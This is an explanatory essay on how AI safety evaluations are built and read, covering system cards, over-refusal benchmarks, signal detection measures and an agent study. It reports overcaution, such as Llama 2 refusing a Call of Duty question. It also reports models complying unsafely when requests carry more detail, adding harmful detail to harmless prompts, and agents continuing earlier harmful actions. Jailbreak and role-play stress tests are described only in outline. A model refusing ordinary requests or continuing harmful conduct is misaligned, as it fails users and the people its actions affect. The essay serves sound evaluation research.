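Developers report their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the rate of safe responses by category on difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

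Comparing old and new models on such prompts can exaggerate the new model's improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail at random on 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that the older model failed. The older model would score 0% on them and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it could still account for some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

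The card also gives Astra a lower score than its predecessor for hate on requests that combine text and images, but OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant. A difference in a single category can arise by chance. In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 prompts, and the newer one does worse on eight and better on two. Its score is 6 points lower, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

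OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which makes the test a better check on generalisation. In another test, an attacker can adapt over several turns and make repeated attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, which is a much stricter standard than averaging across attempts.

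An overall verdict can hide differences between harm topics. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's performance as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6's, but on cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably and also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

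Figures from different companies are rarely comparable, because each company uses its own prompts, policies and judges. The safeguards around the model can also differ. OpenAI runs its tests of difficult prompts without the extra safeguards of the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a difference between Fable and Mythos on those topics could come from the safeguards rather than the model's training.

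Even one company's figures go out of date. OpenAI warns against comparing the Astra results with scores in its older cards because its policies, test prompts and graders have changed. Models also change after release. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anyone choosing between two models for a particular topic or language should run the current versions on the same prompts, with the same judge and the safeguards users will have.

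## Testing whether behaviour follows intent and context

A model that refused every request would pass any test of consistency, because its safety decision would never change with the run, the wording or the language. Evaluations therefore also need to test whether the response changes when the user's purpose or situation warrants it.

### The same words with a different meaning

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others set violence in a video game, ask for a definition or concern a historical event. A model that answers everything would get full marks on these questions, so the researchers also made 200 unsafe ones by changing as few words as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person.

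The researchers labelled the responses by hand. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a safe setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

Almost everyone would agree that a question about a soft drink is safe, but some other labels depend on the developer's policy. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might want this much caution about privacy, even if it causes some needless refusals. They also accept that a developer might want to refuse some requests set in fiction, because users can disguise harmful requests as stories. A model that follows either policy will score worse on the test, even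 though it is behaving as its developer intended.

A bad result on XSTest reveals a specific weakness, but a good one proves little, because every question is a single short English sentence.

### The same task with a different purpose

XSTest uses similar wording for different requests, whereas a matched set keeps the task the same and changes the user's purpose. Suppose the task is to work out who writes an anonymous blog. In the benign version, a blogger asks how to check whether their own posts reveal who they are. In the ambiguous version, the user asks how to identify an anonymous blogger and gives no reason. In the malicious version, the user wants to find the blogger in order to threaten them.

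Uppaal and colleagues published OpenSafeIntent, a benchmark of 115 matched sets of prompts, in July 2026. They started from harmful prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced each prompt to a general topic and sorted it by area of harm and type of task. The researchers kept the topics on which the two models agreed, and GPT-5.4 added more where a combination of harm and task was rare. GPT-5.4 then wrote the three versions in each set, and Claude checked the intent of each one. GPT-5.4 rewrote any version that failed, and the researchers discarded sets that still failed. The benchmark has 805 prompts, including four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt.

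Four computer science students reviewed the sets. They accepted all the benign and malicious labels and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. Their agreement is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because they answered questions such as whether the benign prompt was actually benign. Sorting unlabelled prompts into the three kinds would have been a harder test. People can also agree that a prompt is ambiguous and still disagree about how much help the model should give.

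The benchmark's Mean Safety score is the share of all responses that are safe, and its Triplet Safety score is the share of sets in which all three responses are safe. Suppose two models each answer ten sets, or 30 prompts, and each gives six unsafe responses. Both have a Mean Safety of 80%, but Triplet Safety is 80% for a model whose unsafe responses all fall in two sets and 40% for one whose unsafe responses are spread over six.

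Uppaal and colleagues found such differences among the 20 models they tested. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety. Averaged over models, Triplet Safety was highest for sets that asked for plans and procedures and considerably lower for those that asked for explanations or troubleshooting. A model may treat a request for step-by-step instructions as risky, but an explanation can reveal a dangerous mechanism without looking like instructions.

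The benchmark also measures utility, which penalises needless refusals. An unsafe response scores 0, and a safe one is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The average across all models was 0.42, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average at 0.56. Malicious prompts lower these figures because they leave little room for safe help. But when the researchers left them out and took the lower of the benign and ambiguous scores in each set, the average was still only 0.44. Where both of those responses were safe, utility was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous prompt than on the benign one. Models therefore lost utility mainly by giving unsafe responses rather than by being too guarded.

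The scores are least reliable on the ambiguous prompts, which matter most here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the severity of each response from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its scores with human ones. Its average error was 0.78 on ambiguous prompts and about 0.2 on the others. Nearly all the error on ambiguous prompts was in one direction, apparently towards leniency. If so, the models were less safe on these prompts than their scores indicate. Claude and GPT-5.4, which wrote the prompts, were also among the 20 models tested.

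### Recognising the intent and acting on it

When GPT-5.4 answered an ambiguous prompt unsafely, it could usually recognise that the prompt called for limits. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same kind of failure with harmful requests. Its benchmark has 120 high-risk intents, each worded in four ways that differ in how much concrete detail they give and whether they name the risk. Each model was given every prompt twice, once to state what the user wanted to do, to what and why, and once simply to respond.

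The researchers compared vague wordings with more specific ones, using only the 2,335 of 3,000 pairs in which the model identified the intent both times. Averaged over 25 models, the refusal rate was 17.5 percentage points lower for the specific wording, and unsafe compliance was 10.7 points higher. So models often recognised a risky purpose but became more willing to help when the request included more detail.

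This conclusion depends on how well a model must identify the intent. When the researchers required a perfect score, only 766 pairs remained. The differences shrank to 6.4 and 3.7 points, and neither was statistically clear. Part of the original effect may therefore come from models that only partly understood the request.

The labels are also debatable. To make the prompts safe to publish, the researchers left out all steps, tools and targets, which makes it hard to say when a response becomes unsafe. In an audit of 400 cases, chosen to include many borderline ones, the automatic labels for unsafe compliance agreed with the human consensus 76.5% of the time. The extra detail can make a request look more legitimate, and people may disagree about whether a model should take that into account.

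### Better judgement or more caution

If a model starts to refuse a larger share of harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them or more willing to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, the theory places every case on a single scale of evidence, and the observer responds when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a language model, the evidence is how harmful a request appears, and the response is a refusal.

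Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Discriminability ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) are

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.9)=1.28$ and $z(0.1)=-1.28$. A higher $d'$ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily.

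A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. Suppose that after further training it refuses 97% of harmful requests and 26% of harmless ones. Its safety score has risen by 7 points and it has become more cautious ($c$ is now about −0.62), but it is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart ($d'$ is now about 2.52).

Shares of 0% and 100% would give infinite values. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, the full refusals in the XSTest results give the following values:

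| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2, Meta's system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Meta's system prompt made Llama 2 more cautious but no better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. Mistral's safety prompt seems to have made its model both more cautious and better at telling them apart, although the estimate for the model without the prompt is based on only two refusals of safe questions.

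The same measures can show what changed between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act, with abstaining in place of refusing. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, $d'$ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32 while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but hardly better at judging when to. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, $c$ also rose, but $d'$ improved from 1.37 to 1.78.

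Irrelevant context can also change how readily a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image can have this effect, even though the image contains no information about the user's purpose.

### What a system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Each of the eight prompt families had its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Within each family, some prompts only named the priority, some also said when to apply it, and some added what to do in doubtful cases. Ten open models answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt.

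The prompts mainly affected caution. The average $c$ was 0.553 with prompts that put answering first and 0.302 with those that put refusing first, and all 13 models moved in this direction. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The prompt family also affected $d'$ somewhat, but the significant differences were only about 0.2 and varied in direction between models.

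Clearer instructions had a similar effect:

| Instructions | Average $d'$ | Average $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Priority only | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| With conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| With conditions and a fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The fall in $c$ was statistically clear, but the changes in $d'$ were not.

The choice of model mattered far more for discrimination. Among the ten models that answered all 850 requests, the average $d'$ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88, but these three answered only 28 to 30 XSTest questions because of cost. Only eight of the 28 questions that all the models answered were unsafe, so the ranking of these three is unreliable.

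The calculation also treats all non-refusals alike. If a model answers a harmful request with safe, limited help, as safe-completion training encourages, the response counts as a failure to refuse. A model can therefore have a low $d'$ and still recognise harm well. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, added to the problem. It was given the response but not the request. A human rater classed 27 of 105 responses as safe help, but the judge classed only five of those as safe help, 15 as full compliance and six as refusals.

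Despite these weaknesses, the pattern held when the researchers repeated the analysis on different sets of requests. A developer can use a system prompt to make a model more or less cautious, but will probably need a better model or further training to reduce both unsafe compliance and over-refusal at once.

### Comparing the severity of prompt and response

Refusal rates don't measure how harmful the remaining responses are. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of prompts and responses separately, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, some of them harmless, on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt without a system prompt or content filter.

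The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The middle figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes harmless answers to harmless prompts. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Prompt | Total | Less severe response | Equally severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 854 | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| Harmless | 396 | Not possible | 364 | 32 |

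Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed a harmless prompt. In those 32, the models added harmful detail that nobody requested, nearly always at the lowest level of severity. In the other eight, the prompt was already harmful and the response stayed on the subject. A filter that checks only prompts would miss the 32 responses to harmless prompts, which make up 23% of all harmful responses.

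About 25% of the sexual prompts got a response that was also sexual to some degree. In the other three categories, harm persisted in the response for 7% to 11% of prompts.

This method shows the direction and size of a change in severity, which a refusal rate can't. But severity describes the text rather than the user's purpose, so a novelist's violent scene and a real threat might get the same rating, although a model should help with only the first. Two annotators independently rated only 571 of the 1,250 pairs, so some ratings reflect one person's judgement.

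Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts with six models. Severity fell for 86.6% of the harmful prompts, close to the 89.3% in the main study. This is weak confirmation because a GPT-5 grader supplied the ratings. When the researchers tested such a grader on the responses that people had rated, only 23% of its harmful labels were correct.

### Searching for each model's boundary

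A fixed test tells a developer little once a model passes nearly all of it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, instead search for prompts that a model passes about half the time. They use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the prompt's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of passing a prompt of difficulty 1 and an 88% chance of passing one of difficulty −1. Prompts whose difficulty is close to the model's ability are the most informative, because their results are the hardest to predict.

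Nine reference models answered each prompt 40 times to establish its difficulty. There are separate scales for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. If a new model falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program makes new prompts. It takes a plain request and adds features that make the right response harder, such as a role-play for a harmful request or alarming language for a harmless one. If the model passes a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the prompt scores

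$$r=1-2\,|\hat p-0.5|$$

A prompt that the model passes half the time scores 1, and one that it always passes or always fails scores 0. The program then favours the requests and features that have scored well.

The researchers tested five models from outside the reference group. On each scale, zero is the average of the reference models:

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
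|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 |

Falcon was the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones, as expected of a very cautious model. Olmo was above average on both, which suggests it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

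A single difficulty score can't fully describe a prompt, because models have different weak topics. For the harmful requests that the search found, the formula's predictions typically missed the observed pass rate by about 20 percentage points, whereas chance alone would explain about 8. Some intent labels may also be wrong, because each prompt keeps the label of the original plain request even though a language model may have changed the meaning when rewriting it.

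The search is most useful for finding prompts on which a model's decision flips between runs, which a developer can then study or use in training. Its results give little indication of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find difficult prompts.

### When the context contains earlier misconduct

An AI agent usually chooses its next action after reading a record of what it has already done. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested whether a record of harmful actions leads to more of them. Each of 100 scenarios, in areas such as finance, healthcare and research, described three harmful actions that had already taken place. The model then chose its next step from two safe and two unsafe options.

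With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step. The researcher then added one sentence to the system prompt, favouring continuity with past conduct, and the same four models chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of the scenarios.

The sentence did not have this effect by itself. When the earlier actions were all safe, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. Changing the order of the options also made little difference. The smaller models from the same companies were much less affected, at 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that more capable models are better at continuing a pattern in their context, including a harmful one. Some models chose unsafe steps even with the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of the scenarios.

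An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain. Each model answered each scenario only once per condition. When a later experiment again used three unsafe actions with the added sentence, the rate for Opus 4.7 was about 70% instead of 91%. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and they selected an action from a list but did not carry it out.

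Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios and decided which actions were harmful, and no second person checked those labels. Many of them are hard to dispute, such as those in a scenario where the options include reporting a leaked exam and sharing its answers with friends. How far a model should follow an instruction to stay consistent is more debatable. Developers have good reasons to want an agent to continue a plan, and a model that ignored all such instructions would do well on this test but make a poor agent. A matched version of the test would also check that the model continues a harmless plan when it ought to.
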